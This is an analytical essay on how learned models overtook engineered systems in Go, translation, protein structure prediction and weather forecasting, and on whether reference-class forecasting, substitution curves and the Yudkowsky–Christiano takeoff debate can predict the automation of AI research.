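A stricter forecaster could require machine learning to beat physical weather models at probabilistic forecasts. Google DeepMind first reported in a December 2023 preprint, a year before *Nature* published the paper, that GenCast beat ECMWF's physical ensemble on the great majority of measures. Using the preprint's date would make the warning time more than three years.

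The warning therefore lasted between ten months and about four years, depending on the choices, and was usually two years. This probably overstates the warning a little, because people can identify a "first strong sign" only afterwards, and the table omits early results that looked just as promising but led nowhere.

The gap between overtaking and adoption depends far more on the dates chosen. For proteins, it shrinks from two and a half years to seven months if the overtaking is dated one contest later. The clearest contrast, between translation and weather, remains whichever dates are used. Google could switch quickly because it had a better translator, controlled the whole service, and did not need the old system once the new one worked.

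### Who came closest

The next table compares a typical expert view in each field with the nearest forecast on record. Errors are the forecast year minus the actual year, so a positive number means the forecast was too late.

| Field | Typical view | Error | Nearest forecast | Its maker's method | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 2024 (median of seven dated forecasts) | +8 | 2015 (Yamashita) | Trend in playing strength | −1 |
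| Translation | Small gains, with networks as components | No date | Large further gains (Google's 2014 paper) | Early results from a barely tuned network | No date |
| Protein structure | Late 2020s for accurate models (AlQuraishi's later recollection) | +7 to +9 | 2022, for the overall shape (AlQuraishi) | Trend line through CASP scores | +2 |
| Weather | No learned model making the whole forecast by 2031 (ECMWF's plan) | +9 or more | Learned models can in principle beat physical ones (Keisler, February 2022) | Results of his own network | No date |

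Only two of the four fields produced a dated forecast that can be properly checked. The weather figure comes from treating a plan as a prediction, which is a little unfair to ECMWF. Go has most of the dated forecasts because it is easier to put a year to a match against a champion than to a general improvement in translation.

Feng-hsiung Hsu's "by 2017" was also right about Go, but it was a deadline and would have been wrong only if AlphaGo had taken another year or two, whereas Yamashita named a specific year. The two closest dated forecasts, Yamashita's and AlQuraishi's, both came from extending a line on a chart, but Bob Hearn also extended a trend and got 2040, which weakens the case for the method.

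The choice of trend line also affected forecasts for protein structure prediction. According to AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020), the best score on the hardest targets was about 40 in 2016, just under 60 in 2018 and 87 in 2020. A line through the first two points reaches 85 in about 2021, a year earlier than AlQuraishi's projection. But a forecaster in 2018 had also seen a decade in which scores hardly moved, so AlQuraishi had reason not to rely entirely on the contest's two best years to that point.

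### Did forecasts improve once a learned model was competitive?

One would expect forecasts to improve after the first competitive result, because forecasters no longer had to guess whether learned models would work, only when.

Errors in years are a poor way to test this, because a forecast made twenty years ahead has more room to go wrong than one made two years ahead. A fairer measure divides the wait that the forecaster predicted by the wait that followed. Piet Hut said a hundred years and the wait was nineteen, so his ratio is about 5. All seven dated Go forecasts came before December 2014:

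- Coulom and Bostrom, 10 years against 2: ratio 5
- Hut, 100 against 19: about 5
- Hearn, 32 against 8: 4
- Levy, 41 against 22: about 2
- Hsu, at most 10 against 9: about 1
- Yamashita, 4 against 5: 0.8

The median forecast put the event four times as far away as it was. The two forecasts from 2014 were off by only eight years, but by this ratio they were as wrong as Hut's, which was off by more than eighty.

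Very few dated forecasts exist from after the first competitive result. AlQuraishi's 2018 projection was four years, twice the actual two. In early 2015, Michael Bowling told Miles Brundage that superhuman Go was at most five years away, which was correct, since it took about one. Two forecasts from different fields suggest that people's forecasting improved but are not enough to show it.

The opinions that gave no date for the change are more numerous and less encouraging. After a competitive learned model existed, Google's translation team, *MIT Technology Review* on Go, and Durran and Keisler on weather all expected much more from the approach, and these four were right. Manning doubted that deep learning would bring large gains in translation, Koehn's group kept neural networks as components, Rasp and Thuerey thought that learned weather models would stay behind, and ECMWF planned accordingly.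 These four were wrong about what came next.

The optimists and the skeptics were both close to the evidence. Manning had co-authored one of the best neural translation systems of 2015, and Rasp and Thuerey had built the best learned weather model of 2020. The two groups differed more in how they interpreted an early network's weaknesses. Google's team stressed how little tuning its network had received, and Durran stressed how few variables his needed. Rasp and Thuerey saw gains from bigger networks level off and concluded that the data had run out. Both interpretations were reasonable when based on one small network, and the optimists were right in Go, translation and weather. But a survey of fields where learned models disappointed would find many optimists who reasoned the same way.

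Protein specialists also changed their minds slowly after 2018. *AlphaFold*, an article for players of the protein-folding game Foldit, called the first AlphaFold an incredible achievement but considered the problem far from solved, since the program often struggled with proteins that had few known relatives. The article described the program accurately but did not anticipate that the next version would arrive in two years. In the week of the AlphaFold 2 result, a doctoral student wrote on Blopig, a blog by protein researchers at Oxford, that he had chosen his topic expecting several more years of work along many lines and might now need a new one.

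Forecasts improved most clearly only after the decisive result was public. On Metaculus, opinion about Go shifted sharply only after the news that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, and most of the warning time had passed by then.

### The Fisher-Pry model of substitution

Economists have studied replacement for much longer than AI researchers have, usually with goods such as synthetic and natural fibres. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, proposed a model that fitted a wide variety of such cases remarkably well. It assumes that the old and new methods meet the same need, that the new one will go on to replace the old one completely, and that the new one's share grows at a proportional rate that depends on how much of the old is left. If f is the new method's share, then

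df/dt = 2α f(1 − f)

Growth is slow at first because few people use the new method, fastest at one half, and slow again at the end because few people are left to convert. Solving the equation gives

f/(1 − f) = exp(2α(t − t₀))

where t₀ is the date at which the share reaches one half and α sets the speed. The left side is the ratio of new to old. At 10% it is 1/9 and at 90% it is 9, so it has to grow 81-fold between them. The time this takes is ln 81 / 2α, or about 2.2/α years. On a chart with a logarithmic scale, the ratio follows a straight line, so two early points are enough to draw the whole future course. That is the model's attraction for forecasters.

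The WMT translation contest is the only one of the four cases with a count of entrants. Bojar and colleagues received 68 entries in 2015 and 102 in 2016. Bojar, Federmann and colleagues (2018) sorted the 2018 systems by type in *Findings of the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT18)*. Twenty-nine used the Transformer (a network design built on attention), four used an older neural design, three were phrase-based and two were rule-based.

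| Contest | Neural | Counted | Share f | ln(f/(1 − f)) | Share on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 5 | 68 | 7% | −2.5 | 5% |
| 2016 | About 14 | 102 | 14% | −1.8 | 21% |
| 2017 | No count | No count | "Almost all" (Koehn) | Not known | 55% |
| 2018 | 33 | 38 | 87% | +1.9 | 85% |

A least-squares line through the three counted years has a slope of 1.53 a year, so α is about 0.76. On this fit, the halfway point falls just before the 2017 contest, and the rise from 10% to 90% takes 2.9 years.

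The figures for 2015 and 2016 count a system once for each translation direction it entered, while the 2018 figures count each system once. Counting institutions in 2015 would give one in 24, or 4%, and a slightly steeper line.

The larger problem is 2017, when the line gives 55% but Koehn, who helped to run the contest, said that almost all entries were neural. *Urdu-English Machine Transliteration using Neural Networks* (2020) has the stronger claim that every entry was, which can't be right because the proceedings describe a rule-based system. If "almost all" means 90%, adding it to the fit shortens the takeover to about two and a half years but still leaves the line at 69% for 2017. The teams switched in a single year. They had all seen the results of August 2016, when Sennrich and colleagues reported that Edinburgh's neural systems were the best or tied for best among entries using only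 the supplied data in seven of the eight directions they entered. Contestants start afresh each year and have no installed equipment to pay off, so nothing spread their decisions over several years.

The model would have been useless as a forecast. A line drawn through the first two points in August 2016 would have had a slope of 0.70, reaching 50% in 2018 or 2019 and 90% in about 2022. The actual share reached 90% in 2017, about five years sooner. The curve is also based on only fourteen entries, eight of them from one university.

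Three phrase-based entries remained in 2018, and only one looks like an ordinary attempt to compete with the method. The University of Helsinki submitted its 2016 system without retraining it, mainly as a baseline for a test of Finnish grammar. Another entry was an experiment in learning to translate without any translated sentences. Fisher and Pry's curve approaches 100%, but an old technique can survive for years as a baseline.

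Weather centres don't fit the curve, partly because the learned share, f, depends on what is counted. It is already high if we count the major centres that run a learned model. It is half if we count forecasts in NOAA's combined ensemble, which pools 31 learned and 31 physical ones, and it will stay there as long as NOAA keeps that design. It is tiny if we count computing power, since NOAA's learned forecast uses 0.3% of what its physical one does. On all three measures, the learned share can rise without any reduction in the use of physical models.

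A centre that adopts a learned model still needs the physical one, which breaks the substitution model's assumption that one method replaces the other. Only a handful of global centres exist, and each decides once every few years, so adoption happens in steps rather than along a smooth curve. The substitution model might describe a narrower contest, such as which forecast ECMWF's users look at first, but nobody has published those shares.

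Even where the curve fits, it does not measure how fast the new technology is improving. *Killer Technologies* (2019) quotes Fisher and Pry's own warning that the speed of a substitution reflects the imbalance between the competing technologies and is "not a simple measure of the pace of technical advance." Learned weather models improved at least as fast as neural translators did, but users of the weather models had more reasons to keep the old system.

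### What the winners had in common

| Condition | Go | Translation | Protein structure | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large clean dataset | 30 million positions from online games, then self-play | Millions of translated sentence pairs | About 170,000 known structures | Hourly global maps from 1979 |
| Accepted test | Matches, ratings, handicaps | WMT, since 2006 | CASP, since 1994 | Forecast scores; WeatherBench from 2020 |
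| More compute than the field had used | Yes | Somewhat | Yes | Yes |
| Newcomer with a large team | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly |

The first two conditions held in all four cases, and anyone could see them years in advance. In every field except Go, specialists had built the dataset used to train the model that overtook their own methods. Amateurs had played the Go games, but experimental biologists had solved the protein structures, and ECMWF had produced the weather maps with its own physical model. In translation, the contest organisers gave every team the same material, which came to about 4.6 million sentence pairs for German and English in 2016. Phrase-based systems had been trained on most of those collections for years.

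Having a dataset and a test is not enough to predict when machine learning will overtake an engineered system. CASP had run for 22 years before Xu's network, and WMT for eight before the first attention paper. Chess had both a dataset and a test, but its engines survived by incorporating a neural network.

Experts could see chips getting faster and AI laboratories spending more, and they knew the 1990s translation networks had failed for lack of computing power. But they couldn't foresee that someone would use the growing computing power on their problem. Translation needed the least additional computing power of the four cases, and university groups could afford what they used. In weather, an observer in 2020 could have estimated the cost of a training run as large as FourCastNet's and found it small for a technology company.

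Experts had almost no warning of the newcomers. DeepMind beat Fan Hui at Go in private and announced it three months later, and in 2018 the protein specialists were watching Xu, not DeepMind. But machine learning could succeed without a large newcomer. Edinburgh's winning translation paper has three authors, from a group that had been building phrase-based systems for years, and Keisler, working alone, brought weather networks to rough parity with conventional forecasts. Large teams probably hastened the wins in Go and proteins, where the runners-up were well behind. In weather, three companies and one individual produced competitive systems within eleven months, which suggests that the problem had come within reach of anyone who tried.

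In early 2016 Brundage asked which fields already had enough data and computing power for superhuman performance, and whether people should be surprised if Google soon announced an assistant highly competent in language. He called this a difficult question. Hardly anyone was asking it about translation, though Google's new translator was seven months away.

### Three kinds of misjudgement

People who got these cases wrong were wrong about different things, and someone could be right about one and badly wrong about another.

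Mistakes about the date are the most famous, but outside Go they were smaller than the stories suggest. Mistakes about the method were more common. In each field, experts expected learned models to improve parts of their existing systems. Hsu correctly predicted when machines would surpass humans at Go, but he favored a faster version of Deep Blue and doubted that Monte Carlo methods would play much part in beating the best humans. AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search. Protein specialists expected better contact predictions to feed an elaborate folding program. Schultz and colleagues thought a learned weather model would need some built-in physics. Koehn's group and ECMWF both gave neural networks supporting roles.

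Insiders were partly right to expect that parts of the engineered systems would survive. AlphaGo kept the search, the first AlphaFold kept the alignments of related sequences, and weather networks still take their starting conditions from the physics-based system. Insiders were usually wrong about which part would be replaced, which in protein structure prediction was the folding program.

Specialists were most accurate when forecasting how far the old system would still be needed. Rasp and Thuerey said in 2020 that a learned weather model would depend on data assimilation, and it does. Palmer doubted that AI would replace physical forecasting completely, and the physical models are still running. AlQuraishi said that predicting a protein's final shape would leave the folding process unexplained. Outsiders and enthusiasts tended to underestimate how much the old system would still be needed,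 as Hinton did with radiologists. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi joked that researchers who had bet their careers on making crystallographers obsolete now feared becoming obsolete themselves, and crystallographers are still working.

Translation is the exception. Koehn's list of neural translation's weaknesses implied that phrase-based systems would remain in use for specialised subjects and languages with little data, but within two or three years better training had let neural systems replace them in most of those areas too. Neural translators don't need a phrase table, whereas a learned weather forecast has to start from an analysis of the present weather. Specialists who could name such a dependence on the old system were usually right that it would stay, but predictions based only on a weakness of the new system usually held for a year or two.

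## Whether the pattern can be used to forecast the next jump

In Go, translation, protein structure prediction and weather forecasting, learned models overtook the engineered systems once they became competitive. By late 2026 people were applying something like this pattern to AI research itself. Forecasters have an established method for predicting a new case from old ones, and it works well for the cost of railways. With learned models, the forecast depends heavily on which old cases the forecaster counts.

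### Forecasting from similar cases

In the mid-1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team in Israel writing a school textbook on judgement and decision-making. He asked each member how long the project would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had already known this when giving an estimate similar to everyone else's. The team took eight more years to finish the book.

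Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a remedy in 1979, and Dan Lovallo and Kahneman adapted it for managers in 2003. They contrasted the inside view, a forecast built from the details of the case at hand, with the outside view, which starts from what happened to others. The method, now called reference-class forecasting, has five steps:

1. Choose the reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one.
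2. Find the distribution of their outcomes.
3. Guess where in that distribution the new case falls.
4. Estimate how well such guesses have predicted outcomes before, as a correlation r between 0 and 1.
5. Pull the guess towards the average of the class:

corrected forecast = class average + r × (guess − class average)

The textbook team guessed it would finish in about two years, but the teams that finished had taken perhaps 8.5 years on average. If the correlation between forecasts and actual times is 0.2, the corrected forecast is 8.5 + 0.2 × (2 − 8.5) = 7.2 years. This calculation leaves out the 40% of teams that never finished.

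Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish specialist in large construction projects, put the method to use. In 2002 he and his colleagues published the costs of 258 transport projects. Nine in ten had cost more than planned, and the railways had overrun by 45% on average. From such figures he calculated for the British transport ministry that a rail budget needed an extra 40% for an even chance of staying within it, and 57% for a four-in-five chance. Adding 57% to the basic estimate of £255 million for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh gave £400 million, while the planners had allowed about £320 million. A line covering much of the same route opened in 2014 and cost £776 million, so the outside view was closer than the planners' figure but still far too low.

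Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke made a broader comparison in 2016, using a collection of finished projects, mostly in construction. Forecasts based on reference classes were more accurate for both cost and duration than the usual methods, which simulate or track the individual project.

Forecasting from past cases suits railway projects better than contests between a learned model and an established engineered system. There are many railways, governments record the costs of bad projects as well as good ones, and "cost" means roughly the same thing each time. Few contests between learned and engineered systems are well documented, nobody keeps a register of them, and "won" can refer to any of several stages years apart.

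### Which fields to count

In 1866 the logician John Venn pointed out that a fifty-year-old man with tuberculosis belongs to both the class of fifty-year-olds and the class of tuberculosis patients, two groups that die at different rates. Philosophers used to treat this reference class problem as a difficulty for people who define probability as a frequency. In "The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too" (2007), Alan Hájek argued that the main rival theories of probability each have a version of it. He concluded that probabilities are always relative to some condition, so "the chance that this man dies within ten years" has no value until someone names the class.

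At the end of 2021, someone could also have justified almost any prediction about whether machine learning would overtake the standard weather models. Like Go, translation and protein structure, where learned models had already won, weather forecasting had a large dataset and a respected test. But it also involved simulating fluid flow, where fair comparisons mostly favoured the standard solvers. And meteorologists had used machine learning in supporting roles for a quarter of a century without relying on it for the forecast itself.

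With so few cases, a plain percentage also misbehaves, since four wins out of four would mean certainty. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession avoids this. Suppose that every case has the same unknown chance p of a win, and that before seeing any cases we think all values of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. After k wins in n cases, the chance that the next case is a win is the average of p, weighted by how well each value explains the record (both integrals run from 0 to 1):

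∫ p × pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dp ÷ ∫ pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dp = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that learned models will win in the next field as (wins + 1) / (cases + 2), which is one half when there are no cases. Someone who remembers only the four famous wins would get 5/6, or 0.83. If learned models had also failed in eight fields that nobody wrote about, the estimate would be 5/14, or 0.36.

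At the end of 2021, a forecaster asking whether a learned model would beat ECMWF's physical weather model could have used nine other fields as a reference class. Learned models had clearly won in Go, translation and protein structure, and had not won in docking, tabular data or radiology. Chess and sales forecasting were arguable. AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish, which then adopted a neural network of its own, and boosted trees had won the M5 sales-forecasting contest. Learned models had not really won in fluid simulation, but most people who followed the papers would have thought they had, because McGreivy and Hakim's review of weak baselines did not appear until more than two years later.

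| How the forecaster counts | Wins | Fields | Forecast for weather | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous victories only | 3 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| All nine fields, clear wins only | 3 | 9 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Chess and time series also count as wins | 5 | 9 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Fluid simulation counts as well | 6 | 9 | 0.64 | 0.13 |

The scores use the actual outcome, a win in November 2022, so a higher forecast scores better even if it comes from bad counting. The forecast that left out every failure scored best, and accepting the inflated speed-ups also helped. A single outcome can't show which way of counting is right. Still, all four counts gave a higher chance than the specialists seem to have had in mind. If Peter Dueben's "Unlikely…" about a fully learned model meant 20%, it would score 0.64.

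The strict count treated unfinished contests as losses, even though learned models could still win them. A careful forecaster could have corrected this fault. Docking and small tables were unfinished in 2021, and learned models have since won both. With those two and weather added, the strict count is six fields in ten, which gives 7/12, or 0.58.

The other faults are harder to correct. The sample is biased because people write about the fields where a learned model won or where somebody loudly predicted it would. Laplace's rule also treats the wins as independent, but the same growth in computing power lay behind all of them, and Google or its subsidiary DeepMind was involved in all four famous ones. Ten fields with so much in common probably provide less information than ten unrelated ones would.

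### How often technologies jump

A forecaster who finds ten fields too few can use a far larger class, such as technology in general. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined how often progress on some measure leaps far ahead of its past trend. The researchers looked for inventions that might have caused a leap, found a measure with historical data for each, and worked out the earlier rate of progress. They then calculated how many years ahead of the trend each new record came. In their example, a record has been rising by two units a year when an invention lifts it from 600 to 800 in five years. That rise would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, so the new record comes 95 years early.

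AI Impacts examined 38 trends. Twenty contained at least one jump of ten years or more, and fifteen contained one of a hundred years or more. Many of these rested on patchy data, so it also judged which jumps were robust, meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the past. Twelve, or 32%, had a jump that was both large and robust.

The 32% figure is at best an upper bound, as AI Impacts acknowledges, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Even so, several famous breakthroughs produced no jump. Penicillin, for example, did not put the decline in American syphilis deaths as much as ten years ahead of its earlier trend.

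*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) discusses why ten events produced the large robust jumps. Nuclear weapons are the obvious example. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had improved from about half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, and the first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. They drew on a new source of energy, and the Manhattan Project cost some $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

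The jump in transatlantic speed in 1919, when an aeroplane first crossed non-stop, had a cause more like that of the learned-model cases. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years, but they could not set the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly about 1,600 miles. The first to do so was about four times as fast as the best liners. Grace estimates that if the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had had the range in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. She similarly says that a forecaster could have foreseen the jump from intercontinental missiles by tracking rocket and aeroplane speeds together.

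A forecaster of learned models could try the same thing by plotting the newcomer's progress beside the incumbent's and looking for where the lines cross. In weather, this would have given a date about fourteen months too early, which is still much better than anything the specialists published. The best learned model's error three days ahead fell from 64 m to 27 m in about six months of 2020, while ECMWF's was 16 m. At that pace, the lines would have crossed within four months, around the end of the year. Parity came in February 2022. The learned model's line was too steep because the 64 m came from a deliberately simple network.

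AI Impacts also looked at two trends in AI. Between 1984 and 2018, the rating of the best chess program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list never jumped by even ten years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a blog post from Princeton University's technology policy centre, describes the same steady trend and uses it to argue that exponential growth in computer speed can yield less than exponential growth in performance. Some readers objected that the graph left out AlphaZero, but Stockfish gained more than AlphaZero's lead through ordinary improvements over the next two years. AlexNet, the network whose victory in a 2012 image-recognition contest started the boom in deep learning, also fell short of a ten-year jump, though that trend was based on only two earlier years of results.

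To get a fairer rate, one forecaster took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. Nineteen seemed to have had a jump, thirteen might have, and eighteen probably hadn't. Twelve of the jumps were big. The forecaster guessed that about a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which makes four in fifty, or 8%. That guess is the least reliable step, since the classification rested on one person's reading of encyclopedia articles. For AI, the forecaster raised the figure to 30%, with perhaps a 2% chance each year if a jump ever comes, and admitted that the adjustment had no principled basis. Those numbers imply about a 5% chance of a hundred-year jump within a decade.

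The four overtakings look modest on this scale. AlphaGo came at most about four years early, neural translation's jump equaled about four years of progress, and AlphaFold 2's equaled five to seven. ECMWF's learned model adds half a day to a day of range to rain forecasts, which is five to ten years of progress at the old rate of a day per decade. None of them clearly passes AI Impacts' lower threshold of ten years. The 32% and the 8% are therefore of very little use for predicting whether a learned model will win in some field. An established system can be replaced by one that is only slightly better, so even someone who expects no big jumps should expect more overtakings.

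### Yudkowsky, Christiano and AlphaGo

AlphaGo nonetheless became a central example in a debate about whether AI progress comes in sudden jumps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could improve too suddenly for people to respond, thought it does. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected progress to follow investment. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives Christiano's central prediction that the world economy will double over four years before it first doubles in one. He put the chance of something faster at about one in three, so the two disagreed more about how likely a jump was than about whether one was possible.

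In September 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed how fast Go programs had improved. Christiano said that programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. By DeepMind's estimate, he said, the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the programs of four years earlier, which was roughly on trend. He thought people had given too much weight to an expert who "makes a really bad forecast".

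AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught program that followed AlphaGo, was harder for Christiano to reconcile with the earlier trend. DeepMind's ratings put it 3,200 Elo points above the best program of 2012. At an earlier rate of about 200 points a year, that gain would have taken sixteen years instead of five, which put the program eleven years ahead of schedule. Christiano subtracted at least two years for the extra hardware and something for the way self-play inflates ratings, but his final best guess was still about ten years, up from about five at the start of the conversation.

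Yudkowsky distrusted measuring Go strength in stones because he suspected that somebody had "fiddle[d] their hindsight" until they found a unit that made the past look predictable. Christiano answered that the graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, which seems to rebut the charge in this case. But a commenter at Astral Codex Ten agreed with Yudkowsky's broader point that one can always find a measure, group or period afterwards that makes a straight line fit. The SS Great Eastern, a steamship of the 1850s, is a good example. Both an exponential curve and a hyperbola are reasonable choices for the trend in ship size, but the ship was about 400 years ahead of the first and eleven to thirteen years ahead of the second.

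Yudkowsky and Christiano also complained about each other's choice of comparisons, a dispute Astral Codex Ten calls "reference class tennis". Yudkowsky cited nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers, Bitcoin, the evolution of humans from apes, AlphaGo and AlphaFold. Christiano cited the Industrial Revolution, computers, ships, chess engines and the world economy. Yudkowsky remarked that people who like smooth graphs can always find an industry that has one. Christiano replied that he and others had looked at every example they could find, and asked for a technology other than the nuclear bomb that had made the kind of sudden difference Yudkowsky expected of AI.

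AI Impacts' list of ten gives Christiano some support, because big jumps on a graph are often not big jumps in anything people were paying for. The Great Eastern ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun, a First World War weapon that shot shells 25 miles up, was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked for about a month, and a ship would have been quicker for any message over about 1,400 words.

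Christiano explained AlphaGo by saying that very few people had been trying to write a better Go program. He thought that jumps happen in neglected fields and become rare once a field attracts money. This fits Go, where one or two people wrote each of AlphaGo's strongest rivals. It fits the other three cases only if one defines the field narrowly. Weather forecasting was a large, well-funded international enterprise, but in 2020 only a handful of researchers with one or two graphics cards were working on learned weather forecasting. In 2021, a forecaster could have called weather prediction either crowded or neglected, and the two answers would have led to opposite conclusions about whether to expect a jump.

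Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a page of notes on the debate, quotes an argument for the other side. AlphaGo broke the trend in Go even though its parts had all existed before, so a program can have most of the ingredients without having most of the strength. The notes also include the useful question of what DeepMind's second-best design looked like. If the company discarded many intermediate versions, progress that seemed sudden to outsiders was gradual for its employees.

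*Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* frames the disagreement more usefully, as whether the gains will come from existing systems moving up their own curves or from new systems on steeper ones. All four cases are of the second kind. Phrase-based translation, fragment assembly and physical weather models were still improving at their usual pace when a different kind of program overtook them. So Yudkowsky was right about the mechanism, but the jumps were closer in size to what Christiano expected.

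In October 2021, Yudkowsky noted a small piece of evidence for Christiano's view. When the two resumed their discussion that November, Yudkowsky thought that EfficientZero, a program that could reportedly learn Atari games from very little play, would contradict Christiano's view if the claims held up. DeepMind had already worked hard on the problem, so it was not neglected. Events after 2021 did not settle the matter. The olympiad gold medal of 2025 surprised both of them, but it surprised Christiano more.

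By November 2026, Christiano's forecasts no longer left plenty of time. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies do not slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as seeing "very little chance" that the transition would look smooth. He does not quite concede the old argument here, because progress can be continuous and still be too fast for a government to react to.

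### From mathematics to AI research

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, uses the pattern to forecast from a single case. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he argues that what happened in mathematics will happen next in AI research. Earlier in the year he had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. By mid-November he expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

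He starts from how quickly language models improved at mathematics. In 2023 they could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they struggled with school competitions, in 2025 they won gold at the olympiad, and in 2026 one proved the Navier–Stokes result. He thinks progress was fast because a computer can check the answers, and because a system that can draw on every neighbouring subject and work without rest can find combinations that people have missed.

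Toby Ord, a philosopher whom Patel quotes, objects that AI has learned to prove things but has shown little sign of asking deep questions or founding new areas. Patel accepts this but points out that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem without those abilities. He adds that AI research needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand, so working through a list of conjectures has limited value to them. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, urges colleagues to decide what they want to happen to mathematics instead of asking what will happen to it. AI companies want models that score better, and would accept a training trick that nobody understands.

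Patel's example is the transformer, the 2017 network design that underlies today's language models. Several groups had already found that attention could carry information across long texts, and a friend of his at an AI company argues that somebody could have combined the existing ideas two years earlier. If that is right, a tireless searcher through known ideas would have saved the field two years.

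After one win in one case, Laplace's rule gives a 2/3 chance of another, which is hardly better than having no evidence, so Patel's argument has to rest on its mechanism. The weak point is whether AI research can be checked like a proof. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he answers a reader, Cindy Wu, who wrote that choosing a measure a system cannot game is most of the work. Patel suggests measuring a model's error in predicting text it has never seen, which is easy to compute and hard to dispute, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He says that improvements aimed at one skill have tended to help others, and that the transformer itself was built to win at translation.

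Prediction error is a good measure, and companies have relied on it for years. Other measures call for more caution, since many reported gains in fluid simulation vanished against a fairer baseline. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar complaint about estimates of how long a task AI can finish. For tasks that the AI completes 80% of the time, extrapolations from benchmarks give lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI measured on its own staff's work, and 41 times as long as Google did. The lengths in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times as long as either company measured.

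There is also direct evidence of a speed-up. Patel cites METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress there on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. A doubling is large, but much smaller than the speed-up Patel predicts, in which a single year would bring as much progress as there was from GPT-3 to GPT-6.

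In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) describes AI going from a toy to something nearly indispensable for mathematics in about a year. It often does in minutes what used to take hours. Yet dynomight estimates a personal gain in output of only about 50%, because finding good theorems and explaining them clearly still take as long as before. AI research is similarly held back by the time it takes to run experiments on a limited number of chips.

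Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, bases his longer estimates on that limit. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he says the real disagreement is about a loop that runs on software alone, in which better AI finds better methods, which yield better AI, all on a fixed stock of chips and data. If the loop continued for many rounds, it might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, and his median date for full automation of work is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, puts the chance of such rapid progress above 50%. They agree that their estimates are not hugely different, and that even Erdil's odds are high enough to justify a plan.

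Others accept the faster research but doubt where it leads. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to become superhuman at engineering large training runs within a few years, but doubts that this will make them different in kind. Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that the enthusiasts' position requires AI to depart from the pattern of electricity and the internet, which took decades to change how people live. Using those technologies as the reference class gives yet another forecast.

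### Whether, when and how fast

The reference class is most useful for forecasting whether a learned model will win at a defined task. The strict count gives a probability of a little under 60% when the forecaster knows nothing else about the field. The figure should be higher for a field with plenty of data, a trusted test, results that are easy to check and a rich sponsor, but nobody can say how much higher. People identified those conditions by looking at the winners, so they still need to be tested on undecided fields. Building a better reference class by 2030 would require listing the undecided fields now, including the dull ones, and following up on all of them.

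Past wins by learned models give a rough way to estimate the date of the next one. At the end of 2021 a forecaster could have noted that learned models had typically won about two years after the first strong sign, and added two years to Rasp and Thuerey's result of August 2020. That gives August 2022, three months before Pangu-Weather. But this method works only for fields where the learned model goes on to win. The Fourier neural operator of 2020, with its reported thousandfold speed-up, looked like an equally strong sign in fluid simulation, and the same method would have predicted a win in 2022 that has not happened. A sensible forecast multiplies the chance that the sign is real, perhaps 60%, by the chance of a win within two years if it is, perhaps 50%, which gives about 30% overall.

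Past cases are less useful for predicting how quickly people will drop the old system. In Go and translation the switch took about a year, so a forecaster in 2021 who relied on those cases would have expected physical weather models to be switched off by late 2023, but they are still running. Whether the new system depends on the old one is a better guide than any average of past cases.

These cases support a narrower claim about AI research than Patel's. Well-defined, checkable research tasks resemble the fields where learned models won, so a forecaster should expect AI to take over many of them soon, probably sooner than the people who now do them think. A researcher's whole job is more like radiology, since it includes deciding what is worth trying. AI may yet do that part too, but radiology is the only such profession in the record, and AI has not replaced it.

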